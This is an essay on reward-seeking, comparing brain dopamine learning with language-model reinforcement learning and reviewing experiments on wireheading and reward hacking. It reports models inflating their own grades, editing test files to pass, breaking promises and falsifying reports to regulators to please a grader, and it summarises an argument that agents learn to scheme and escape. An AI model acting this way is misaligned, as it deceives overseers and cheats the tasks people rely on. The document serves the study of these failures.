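| Predicts future reward | Value estimates in the striatum | Critic | Many training methods have no critic |
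| Chooses actions | Action selection, partly in the dorsal striatum | Policy, which is the language model itself | The policy has learned from a vast amount of human text before its first reward |

The *advantage* of an action measures how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in the same situation. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) gives the standard definition:

> advantage = value of taking this action here − value of being here

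For a language model, each action is a token (a word or part of a word). Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

Developers have two main ways of estimating the advantage. The first, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a critic. Suppose a model is solving a maths problem, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The critic estimates the model's chance of success at 0.4 before it writes anything, and at 0.7 after it writes a useful first step. The advantage of that step is then 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, which is the prediction error from the temporal-difference rule. PPO can instead use the final score, so if the answer is right, the advantage of the first step is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. PPO usually blends the two. Relying more on the critic's intermediate estimates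 makes the updates less noisy but more affected by the critic's mistakes.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which omits the critic to save computing power. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one has about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless paragraph in a right answer gets as much credit as the decisive step. If all 16 answers get the same score, the policy learns nothing from them.

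*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, gives another reason to drop the critic. A model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the final score is hard to predict from a partial answer. In DeepSeek's tests on maths problems, PPO at its usual setting did much worse than GRPO, but it nearly matched GRPO when the updates used final scores instead of the critic's intermediate estimates.

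*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most open-source developers stopped using critics after DeepSeek-R1. Interest in critics has since revived. Across more than 1,200 training runs in the paper, PPO generally led when each update drew on few attempts, and GRPO often caught up or overtook it when each update drew on many. GRPO needed more attempts per update to catch up on longer and more complicated tasks. Dopamine matches the advantage fairly well under both methods, but GRPO has no critic, so a language model may never have had anything like the striatum's value estimates.

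### Where preferences are stored

People and animals use their value estimates when they choose. Mice offered fat or laser stimulation tended to pick whichever cue set off the larger dopamine response. A PPO critic, by contrast, affects the policy only through training updates. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't throw away your value model!* that developers usually discard the critic after training and deploy the policy alone.

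A trained policy can still use a critic when choosing its output. *Le Critique* (2026) mentions AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human Go players, which used a value network to guide its search through possible moves. Liu and colleagues used a similar method for text. In one example, their policy had to find a positive ending for "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", and its most likely next word was "bad". When the program looked a few words ahead and used the critic to evaluate the possibilities, "person" became the most likely word. Over many such prompts, using the critic raised the success rate by 34 percentage points for positive endings and 26 for negative ones.

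Discarding the critic makes a deployed language model less likely to pursue a high value estimate, because there is no separate estimate left to raise. But a low value estimate for drugs such as heroin seems to restrain people from taking them, and without a critic, any similar restraint in a language model has to be in the policy.

Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain's dopamine system, gives the critic an even larger role in people. His *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023) proposes that human preferences are largely the critic's estimates of future reward. On this account, when someone says they value freedom, their critic has learned to give the thought of freedom a high value, so the thought triggers a dopamine response. The critic must also learn to tell daydreaming about freedom from a plan likely to bring it about, or people could reward themselves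 just by thinking.

Herd hopes this could make AI systems easier to control. Developers could prompt an agent to think about human flourishing, then strengthen the connections to the critic from whatever was active at the time. If the critic governed the agent's plans, the agent would pursue human flourishing. Herd doesn't claim this would solve the whole problem, since developers would still have to decide what they wanted and stop the agent's values from shifting later.

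A commenter objected that heroin would excite the critic enormously, yet most people don't prefer heroin. The commenter thinks people's reluctance is stored in the actor, from a lifetime of experience, so someone who studied only a person's reward circuitry would wrongly conclude that the person wanted heroin. Herd replied that the critic also evaluates the consequences people foresee, such as stealing to pay for the next dose, and gives them a very low value.

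The objection works against anyone who equates preferences with reward, but less well against Herd, because it confuses the effect heroin would have with what the critic currently predicts. In the lever example, pressing the lever would give a reward of 10, but the abstainer's critic values it at 0, which correctly describes the abstainer's preferences. Herd's proposal has more trouble with people who crave a drug and sincerely want to stop, since a single value estimate can't easily represent both. Herd also accepts that people often act from habit, without using the critic's estimates.

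The proposal barely applies to most language models. Editing a PPO critic after training wouldn't change the deployed policy's behavior, because the policy doesn't use the critic. The proposal is better suited to agents that use a critic while planning, as AlphaGo did.

### Other differences, and which way they push

Training uses the grader's score to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but the model usually doesn't see the score. A child who eats a sweet can remember the pleasant feeling and want it again, but a language model has only its changed weights. This makes it harder for a model to come to want reward, because it has to get its idea of reward from something other than having received it. This protection is incomplete, because a coding agent that can run the same tests as its grader can see its likely score before it finishes.

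Pretraining can make a language model more likely to pursue its own reward signal. Children like sweets long before they hear about signals in the brain, but a language model has read about exams, performance targets and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. If it is thinking about its grader when it does well, training can strengthen that thought from the start.

But pretraining also supplies many other motives. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* points out that pretraining turns observation directly into behaviour. A model that sees the letter "a" in some context becomes more likely to write "a" there. People imitate more selectively, and may take up or avoid skateboarding depending on whether they admire or despise someone who does it. A pretrained model therefore starts with habits of speech and thought from people who mostly weren't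 trying to please a grader. Byrnes takes the apparent niceness of today's chatbots as some evidence that they are nice, but warns in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* against extending conclusions about language models to agents that learn mainly from rewards.

The variety of tasks in training may determine which of these motives comes to dominate, because thoughts about the grader can help with every task. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, the less likely the policy was to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training had to be for such reasoning to dominate by the end. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability could be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor. This result shows that reward-seeking could grow from a very small beginning, but not that it does so in real training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*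 adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning. A model that wanted a high score could try to get one directly, whereas a model that wanted to cure a disease would first have to work out why scoring well on a spelling task would help.

Training also involves far more attempts than a human life. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million graded answers. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a way to cheat its grader on each attempt. A person with the same odds who made one attempt a day for 80 years would have about a one in four chance of ever finding it. In a million attempts, the policy would almost certainly find it, and would do so about ten times on average.

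GRPO can then strongly reinforce the discovery. If one answer in a group of 16 cheats successfully and the rest fail, the cheating answer's advantage is almost 4. If half the answers had succeeded, each successful answer would have had an advantage of 1. Rare successes on hard problems therefore get the strongest reinforcement per answer, whether they are honest or not. So inexperience protects people who have never tried heroin, but it probably gives a trained policy little protection against any exploit within its reach. The policy may still learn only a habit of cheating, without any interest in reward.

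Developers usually freeze a model's weights before deploying it. If a deployed model raises its score by some trick, that won't make it more likely to use the trick again in the next conversation. This rules out the most direct equivalent of addiction, in which each dose changes what the user wants. But it also removes the restraint that comes from foreseeing such a change, since a model with frozen weights can collect a false reward without risking its other goals.

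Finally, evolution may have favoured people who resisted false rewards, but language models have not gone through thousands of generations of such selection. Developers do something similar on a shorter timescale when they train a model, watch what it does, and change the training if they dislike the result. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to work well until an agent can anticipate it and hide what it wants. The lack of evolutionary history makes reward-seeking somewhat more likely in models, though the evidence that evolution gave people this resistance is weak.

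### Turner's argument that reward won't be the goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* contains the best-known argument that these differences needn't cause much worry. Turner imagines a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin because its trainer presses a reward button whenever it does so. The argument has five steps:

1. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. It doesn't automatically create a desire for reward.
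2. Early in training, the robot's decisions depend on things like rubbish and bins, not on the button.
3. Training therefore gives the robot motives concerned with rubbish before it has any concerned with reward.
4. Once the robot understands the button, it can foresee that pressing it would make it care about the button instead of rubbish. It leaves the button alone because it wants the rubbish put away.
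5. The trainer can keep the button out of reach until the robot understands this.

Turner concludes that trained agents may care a little about reward, but that it probably isn't their main goal. Turner responds to the objection that training selects for reward by arguing that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their goal.

Turner has since weakened the support for step 1. The original essay said that in methods such as PPO, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In November 2022, Turner withdrew this claim because it isn't true in general. An update changes whatever weights would make the rewarded action more likely, and these may include weights that played little part in choosing it. So what the robot was thinking about is an imperfect guide to what training will strengthen.

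Step 2 is plausible for a robot that starts out knowing nothing. Turner asks why such an agent would think about reward any more than about the blue wall of the room it works in. A language model does have a reason to, because it was pretrained on text about graders, and thinking about them helps it predict what will score well. Turner says that the essay doesn't analyse training that starts from a pretrained language model. Step 5 also becomes harder, because a language model's "button" may be a flaw in the grader that nobody has noticed and so nobody can hide.

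In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's claim to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO. These methods adjust the policy directly from its results, without building a model of the world to plan with. One objection to this narrower claim is that these methods can still produce a policy that plans.

For example, suppose a simple network learns that the left lever gives a reward and the right one doesn't. If the experimenter swaps the levers after training ends, the network will keep choosing left. Now suppose the same method is used to train a second network, which has a memory and can see its past rewards, and the levers are swapped many times during training. After a later swap, this network may try the left lever a few times, get nothing and switch to the right, even though its weights are frozen. It has learned to track where the reward is and go there.

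This shows that the training method alone can't guarantee Turner's conclusion. It is less clear how far the example applies to language models, because the second network could see its rewards and most language models can't. The objection is strongest for agents that read test results, user ratings or other signs of how well they are doing.

### Byrnes's argument that imperfect graders teach cheating

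Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning needn't make an agent want the largest possible reward, but is much more worried about what it will want. In *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Nearly every grader fits this description, but Byrnes thinks some human rewards depend on what a person is thinking.

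No such grader catches every lie or broken rule, so it rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" more consistently than "always follow the rules." Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn the first pattern because it predicts reward better.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for following a rule, 2 for breaking it unnoticed, and −2 for getting caught. If the grader catches 90% of violations, breaking the rule earns −1.6 on average. The agent should therefore learn to follow the rule, unless it can tell which violations the grader will miss, in which case it should learn to commit only those. The argument depends on how well the agent can predict its grader's mistakes, which probably improves as agents become more capable.

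Byrnes thinks that if developers set traps and punished agents for falling for them, the agents would mainly learn to recognise traps. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes still wants to be free, and will probably leave if a riot opens the gates. Byrnes also doesn't expect agents to prefer an honest rule because it is simpler. The game-playing program MuZero can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue, so a more capable agent could surely learn that breaking rules is bad except when nobody will notice.

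Byrnes then makes a larger leap, arguing that an agent that likes getting away with things would find it useful to have a copy of itself outside the laboratory, gathering money and computing power. Byrnes concludes that such agents will scheme, meaning they will pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to act against their developers. The argument is mainly about future agents that learn the way brains do, but Byrnes thinks it would also apply to language models if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning.

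In the discussion below the essay, a critic argued that training shouldn't favour secretly gathering power, because training rewards only what pays off within a limited time and gathering power usually takes longer. Byrnes replied that people make plans that extend much further ahead than anything they have been rewarded for, such as a ten-year-old with a 30-year career plan. This answers the objection for agents that plan as people do, but it isn't clear that it does for a language model trained on short tasks.

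The same critic argued that AI systems helping to supervise an agent needn't be perfect, as long as the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. Another commenter noted that an agent could learn to fool a reward function based on its internal states by faking signs of sincerity there. Byrnes partly agreed, which makes it less certain that rewards based on thoughts would solve the problem.

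The first steps of Byrnes's argument seem stronger than its conclusion. An imperfect grader does reward undetected cheating, and an agent can learn to exploit this without thinking about reward. This also undermines Turner's advice to keep the button away until the agent is mature, because the grader's mistakes are present from the start of training. But an agent that commits small, unnoticed violations would have to generalise in a particular way to form a lasting plan to escape. Byrnes gives reasons to fear that it will, but doesn't show that this is the likely result.

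### A forecaster scored before the outcome

Suppose a company trains a language model, the policy, to forecast events up to ten years ahead. It can't wait ten years for each reward, so it trains a critic on old forecasts whose outcomes it knows. The critic reads a new forecast and internally estimates the chance, from 0 to 1, that it will turn out well. The company bases the policy's reward on this value estimate, giving 1 if it is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

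The model must now give the probability that a certain bridge will close for major repairs by 2036. The evidence suggests 30%, but the critic has learned a bias towards confident forecasts, and only a forecast near 10% will score 1.

| What the model wants | Forecast it submits | After the estimate passes 0.5 | If it could edit the recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome: an accurate forecast | 30%, accepting a score of 0 | Keeps working if that would improve accuracy | Has no reason to |
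| The score | 10% | Stops | Edits it |
| A high internal estimate in the critic | 10%, in whatever wording raises the estimate most | Keeps rewriting, to go from 0.6 to 0.9 | Has no reason to, and would rather alter the critic |

If the critic had no bias, all three models would submit 30%, and we couldn't tell from their forecasts what they wanted. Even wanting the outcome isn't entirely safe, because a model that wants its own forecasts to come true could submit 10% and then try to delay the repairs. It would have no reason to do that if it instead wanted people to be well informed.

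Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, did something similar with maths problems. They trained a critic on about 560,000 checked answers, froze it and used its prediction of success as the only reward. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, the critic ranked the right one higher about 96% of the time, or about 84% when both answers were to the same problem. But it gave longer answers lower scores, even among answers to the same problem that were equally right or wrong. With the critic's raw estimate as the reward, the policy stopped reasoning.

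They fixed this by correcting the estimate for length and turning it into a score of 0 or 1, so that raising the estimate further above the threshold added no reward. The policy then did as well as one trained with real checks on its answers. In the original setup, short answers scored better, and training made them more common. This doesn't show that the first policy wanted a high estimate or knew that a critic existed.

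A critic for ten-year forecasts would probably be worse. Li and colleagues' critic could predict success well from the first 256 tokens of an answer, but mostly because it recognised which problems were easy. At that point, it could barely tell good attempts at the same problem from bad ones. A similar critic might give high scores for easy questions instead of good forecasts, and a policy that could choose its questions would learn to choose easy ones. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested critics in simulated household and shopping tasks. For decisions far from the end of a task, they did little better than chance at picking the better of two actions. Those distances were steps in a task rather than years, but the difficulty is similar because there is less to correct the critic when the outcome is further away.

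According to Turner's argument, the thoughts that get the forecaster rewarded will mostly be about bridges, budgets and engineering reports, so it should come to care about those. Byrnes's argument implies that it will learn to be accurate only where the critic can distinguish accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones, which may be rare for ten-year forecasts. Neither argument gives much reason to expect the forecaster to want the critic's internal estimate to be high, because it never observes that estimate and may have no information about it.

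The most likely result may be a policy that wants none of the three and has just learned to write forecasts in the style the critic scores highly. That habit would persist after the company deployed the policy and discarded the critic, whereas a policy that wanted the score might behave differently once it believed nobody was scoring it.

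## What artificial learners do when they can reach or model their reward

The forecaster in the bridge example could neither read nor change its critic's estimate. Recent experiments have given artificial learners much more access than that. The simplest of them closely resembles the experiments in which rats press a lever to stimulate their own brains.

### Agents that can reset their own needs

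In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents with PPO in small grid worlds. In a task called DoorKey, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The reward was nearly 1 for a quick success, less for a slow one and 0 for failure.

Metoyer added a second reward based on three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slightly on every step until the agent did something to relieve it. The agent's drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. This second reward equaled the drop in drive, so it was negative when the drive rose. It is a version of the homeostatic reward that Keramati and Gutkin used to explain how rats regulate their cocaine intake. In some runs, the agent could also take an action whose only effect was to reset all three needs to zero.

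However often the agent uses this action to reset its needs, it can't get more than 0.75 from them in one attempt at the task. Resetting on the first step earns 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step, after 16 steps each need is 0.1 and the drive is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. The agent has lost 0.03 over those steps, and resetting again only recovers that loss.

Reaching the goal adds nearly 1 to that. In all 200 layouts of the task that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46, after discounting, by resetting once or twice and solving the task. An agent that failed could earn at most 0.75, so the reset action gave the agents no reason to abandon the task.

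Even so, agents learned to solve DoorKey in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, agents learned to fetch a ball from behind a locked door in none of 20 runs with the reset action and in all 20 without it. Metoyer also tried penalizing the agent for each reset. The DoorKey runs below all used the same training settings.

| Reward for relieving needs | Reset action | Runs that solved the task | Typical share of steps spent resetting |
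|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not available | 11 of 20 | – |
| Yes | Not available | 20 of 20 | – |
| Yes | Free | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| Yes | Costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| Yes | Costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| Yes | Costs 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

The extra reward helped the agents a great deal until they could satisfy their needs directly, after which they did worse with it than without it. The effect of the penalty surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that only about 3 of 20 runs would solve the task with a penalty of 0.1.

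The agents spent only part of their time resetting their needs. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would reset on 14% of steps. The trained agents reset on 6% or 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, depending on the training settings, and on 19% or 27% when needs grew four times as fast. Their other choices stayed close to random. They usually picked up the key, but they opened the door in only about one attempt in six.

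Metoyer suggests that the problem starts with how much reward an agent can get by acting at random. Such an agent resets its needs about 91 times in 640 steps, which keeps them low and should get it most of the available 0.75. The frequent small rewards for resetting may then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. Nearly every agent reached the goal by chance early in training, but few learned anything from it. Metoyer did not test this explanation. Nearly all the runs also used the same exploration settings, so some might have succeeded with different ones.

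In the untried-lever example, a learner that never explores never presses the lever, but a learner that has tried it returns almost every time. These agents tried the reset action within their first few steps, so inexperience could not keep them from using it. They still didn't repeat it as consistently as the example would suggest, because a second reset soon after the first is worth almost nothing. They behaved more like rats regulating their cocaine intake than like Olds's rats, which pressed for as long as they physically could. They also mostly gave up resetting when it carried a small penalty, much as two-thirds of the mice in one experiment gave up laser stimulation to avoid a mild shock.

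The agents earned less than half of the available reward, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning reliably produces a learner that gets as much reward as it can. Some researchers have proposed capping rewards as a safety measure, because a cap limits what an agent can gain from extreme behaviour. Here the cap removed the incentive to abandon the task, but the agents abandoned it anyway.

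Agents without the reset action sometimes failed in a similar way. When needs grew fastest, the agent in nine of ten DoorKey runs ended up repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. This relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. The agents' total reward averaged −0.94, although solving the task would have earned at least 0.97. Picking up the key had brought immediate reward, and the habit persisted even though it lowered the total. Credit assignment can produce a habit like this in a learner that does not pursue its total reward. But the habit did not persist in the ball task, so it depends on the environment.

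### Models that grade their own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer questions and grade their own answers between 0 and 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward, so the models controlled their reward directly. In another, the models graded themselves in response to the same prompt, but the reward depended on the real quality of the answer. In a control condition, they did not grade themselves.

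The models trained for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. A program scored each summary by how many words and phrases it shared with a reference summary.

A model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward can get a reward of 1 for any answer by giving it a grade of 1. If its answers deserve 0.2 on average, it would get only 0.2 on average by grading honestly. More generally, Africa and Ting prove that when one action always brings the maximum reward and honest work always brings less, an agent that maximises reward will choose that action every time.

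When Llama's own grades set its reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while their quality score stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, the quality score was about 0.20. On average, grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 for summaries and by about 0.20 for film reviews, where it is much clearer whether an answer is right.

However, the models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when their grades did not affect their reward, so control of the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92. Part of the remainder may come from the scoring program, which gives low scores to good summaries that use different words from the reference. On the other two tasks, models whose grades did not affect their reward gave themselves grades that were roughly fair or too low.

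Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add up. But correct answers earned nothing directly in this condition, so Mistral may have just kept an ability it already had. Similarly, Llama's poor summaries don't show that it neglected the task for the sake of the grade, because nothing in this training taught it to summarise well.

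The experiment fits the credit-assignment account closely. Because the prompt was the same whether or not the grades affected reward, the models couldn't have learned from it that high grades led to more reward. Training strengthened the tendency to give whatever grade came just before a large reward, which was a high one. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a dose too small to feel may have learned in much the same way.

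The experiment also supports the prediction that inexperience does little to protect an AI policy, because a model that can write any grade will soon try a high one. But it is weak evidence that either model wanted reward. Larger models might refuse to inflate their grades, or might inflate them less noticeably.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, count behaviour as reward-seeking only if it depends on beliefs about a grader, so a habit of giving high grades doesn't qualify. They tested for this by changing the model's beliefs and observing whether its behaviour changed too.

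If the prompt describes the grader's preferences, capable models may recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between the grader and the users as a test, and wrote its code the way the users wanted. So the researchers supplied the preferences through training rather than in the prompt. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and style guides set in a world where the grader had a certain preference, and trained the model they were testing on them. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model couldn't learn the behaviour by imitation.

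In early attempts, a model that learned that the grader liked a certain style of code might conclude that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers solved this by giving the grader and OpenAI's leadership opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks and the leadership prefers double ones, and another copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses single quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second uses them in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if the model followed the leadership's preference, and zero if it followed neither.

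To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. The method usually identified the right party. But on three of four sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's tendency to favour the grader. That is plausible, but it means the method can miss a motive that was deliberately trained in.

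They then tested four checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed to increase its capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and an invented European law. The differences in how much they sided with each of those other three changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems but uneven on some more complicated tasks.

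Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks by any means while the leadership insists on honesty. The other had learned the same two preferences with the grader and the leadership swapped.

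| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents. So the documents about completion did not teach it to lie, but those about honesty nearly stopped it. The copy that became honest had seen documents saying that the leadership wanted the task done, so a model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern. In a second test, the model could succeed by falsifying a report to regulators, and the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

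A further experiment used a version of gpt-oss-120b, supplied by Redwood Research, that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short programming problems, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original model and 86 points for the one that cheated. A similar pair of models based on Kimi K2.5 had gaps of 2 and 15 points. The documents did not mention test files, so learning one way to cheat seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general.

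These results fit poorly with Byrnes's "finders keepers" explanation, because the grader's influence grew as o3's training went on, after other motives had already had time to gain credit. The growth fits better with the idea that credit gradually shifts towards reward over many different tasks.

They also show how hearsay can affect a learner, since neither checkpoint had received a reward from the grader described in the documents. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both discussed honesty so much, and it made little difference whom they described as wanting honesty. The late checkpoint's behavior depended heavily on what the documents said the grader wanted. Earlier rewards seem to have created an interest that the new information could then direct, as with the smoker who hears about e-cigarettes.

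The method can't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or only to stop training from changing some other goal. In the second case, foresight would make a model in training pursue its reward signal, even though foresight protects people from theirs.

The results also apply only to the kinds of task tested, mostly short coding problems. On more complicated tasks, models sometimes failed to recall what the documents had taught them, so a small gap could reflect forgetting rather than indifference to the grader. The o3 results come from a single training run.

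Newer models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, which monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal activity that represents the grader. When researchers counteracted this activity, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

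### Inputs that work like a drug

For the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), researchers led by Richard Ren showed language models pairs of experiences, such as a conversation about good news and an attempt to trick the model into breaking its rules, and asked which had made the model happier. They used the answers to calculate a score for each experience, so that the model usually chose the higher-scoring one in a pair. They then designed images and texts, which they called "euphorics", to score as high as possible.

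To make a euphoric image, the researchers started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted every pixel to raise the score. The images still look like noise to people, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman holding a baby. One of the texts describes sunlight through leaves, the smell of fresh bread and a loved one's hand.

According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the research, models ranked these images above at least 97% of a set of written descriptions that included "cancer is cured". The models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, although the researchers had optimised the images only for pairwise choices. Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed.

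In the experiment on repeated choice, a model had four unlabelled options, each leading to one kind of image: euphoric, ordinary and appealing, ordinary and unappealing, or optimised to be as unappealing as possible. The model had to try each option once, then chose freely for the rest of the 100 rounds. Three Qwen models chose the euphoric images 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Models were also slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests when the reward was a euphoric image, usually by less than five percentage points.

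The Center for AI Safety calls this "addiction-like behavior", but the choices alone don't justify the comparison. Almost any learner that can remember what it has seen will return to the best of four options. The experiment also didn't test for compulsive use, because the euphoric option carried no penalty. In the mouse choice study, a strong preference for the laser did not predict which mice would keep seeking it despite shocks.

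Euphorics resemble a drug more than a reward channel. Unlike a reward in training, a euphoric image involves no grader and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It enters through the same input as any other picture and makes the model rate what it sees extremely highly, without the good things that a high rating normally indicates. A model's repeated choice of such images is therefore not evidence that it pursues the reward from its training.

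The comparison with drugs is limited because the attraction can't build up from one conversation to the next. Images designed for one model also have little effect on others, which suggests that each exploits quirks in how a particular model processes images.

It is also unclear what the score measures. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) argues that the models' answers could reflect preferences or judgements about value, without any state that works like pleasure. The researchers pasted conversations into the model's context as though it had taken part in them, then asked how the conversations had made it feel. A model could answer consistently by working out what a helpful assistant would feel. The philosopher Jeff Sebo raises the same possibility, as quoted in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026). A model that sees kittens in the noise may also just prefer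 pictures of kittens, in which case it would be mistaken about what is in the image rather than pursuing a state of its own.

The repeated choices fit the prediction that experience creates the attraction, since the models could learn which option led to the euphoric images only by trying it. But researchers had built those images to match what each model already preferred, whereas a drug in Redish's model creates much of its own attraction by distorting what the user learns.

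### Tools for changing an internal state

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested wireheading more directly. They recorded a model's internal activity while it read passages about pleasant states, such as contentment, and unpleasant ones, such as dread. The difference in activity between the two kinds of passage was a pattern they could add to the model's activity to push it in the pleasant direction, or subtract to push it in the unpleasant one.

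The researchers had the model OLMo-2-32B generate text under such a push, removed the push, and then offered the model two tools. One tool applied an unexplained "adjustment", which was the same push, and the other cleared it. When the push was pleasant, the model applied it at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations. Models that had not experienced a push beforehand did so in 10%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers imposed the unpleasant push, the model removed it on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for pushes in random directions.

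So the model showed little sign of even a weak drive to induce a pleasant state, but it often acted to end an unpleasant one. This asymmetry is similar to that in people with Parkinson's disease who take extra medication to avoid the stiffness and anxiety of a dose wearing off. The model's behavior counts somewhat against the prediction that a learner that has experienced a pleasant signal will seek it. But the model had produced only two replies under the push before the offer, and may not have connected the push with the tool. Berg and Kaiser ran this test on only one model.

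Another of their experiments tested what the push makes a model value. The model wrote about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then had it process this text again, with the push active only during the passages about one place. They then switched the push off and asked the model where it would like to continue. Five of the seven models tested tended to choose a place linked with the pleasant push and avoid one linked with the unpleasant push, although the text was the same in every condition.

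In the three models tested, the effect was about as large when the passages described visits by a woman called Maya. The models apparently treated the place as good for anyone, instead of remembering that they had felt good there themselves. The credit-assignment explanation predicts this, and mice behaved similarly when they spent more time in the part of a chamber where a laser had stimulated their dopamine neurons.

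Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of training. The pattern separating pleasant from unpleasant passages already existed after pretraining but had almost no influence on which place the model chose. Most of its influence appeared later, when developers trained the model to favour the better answer in each pair.
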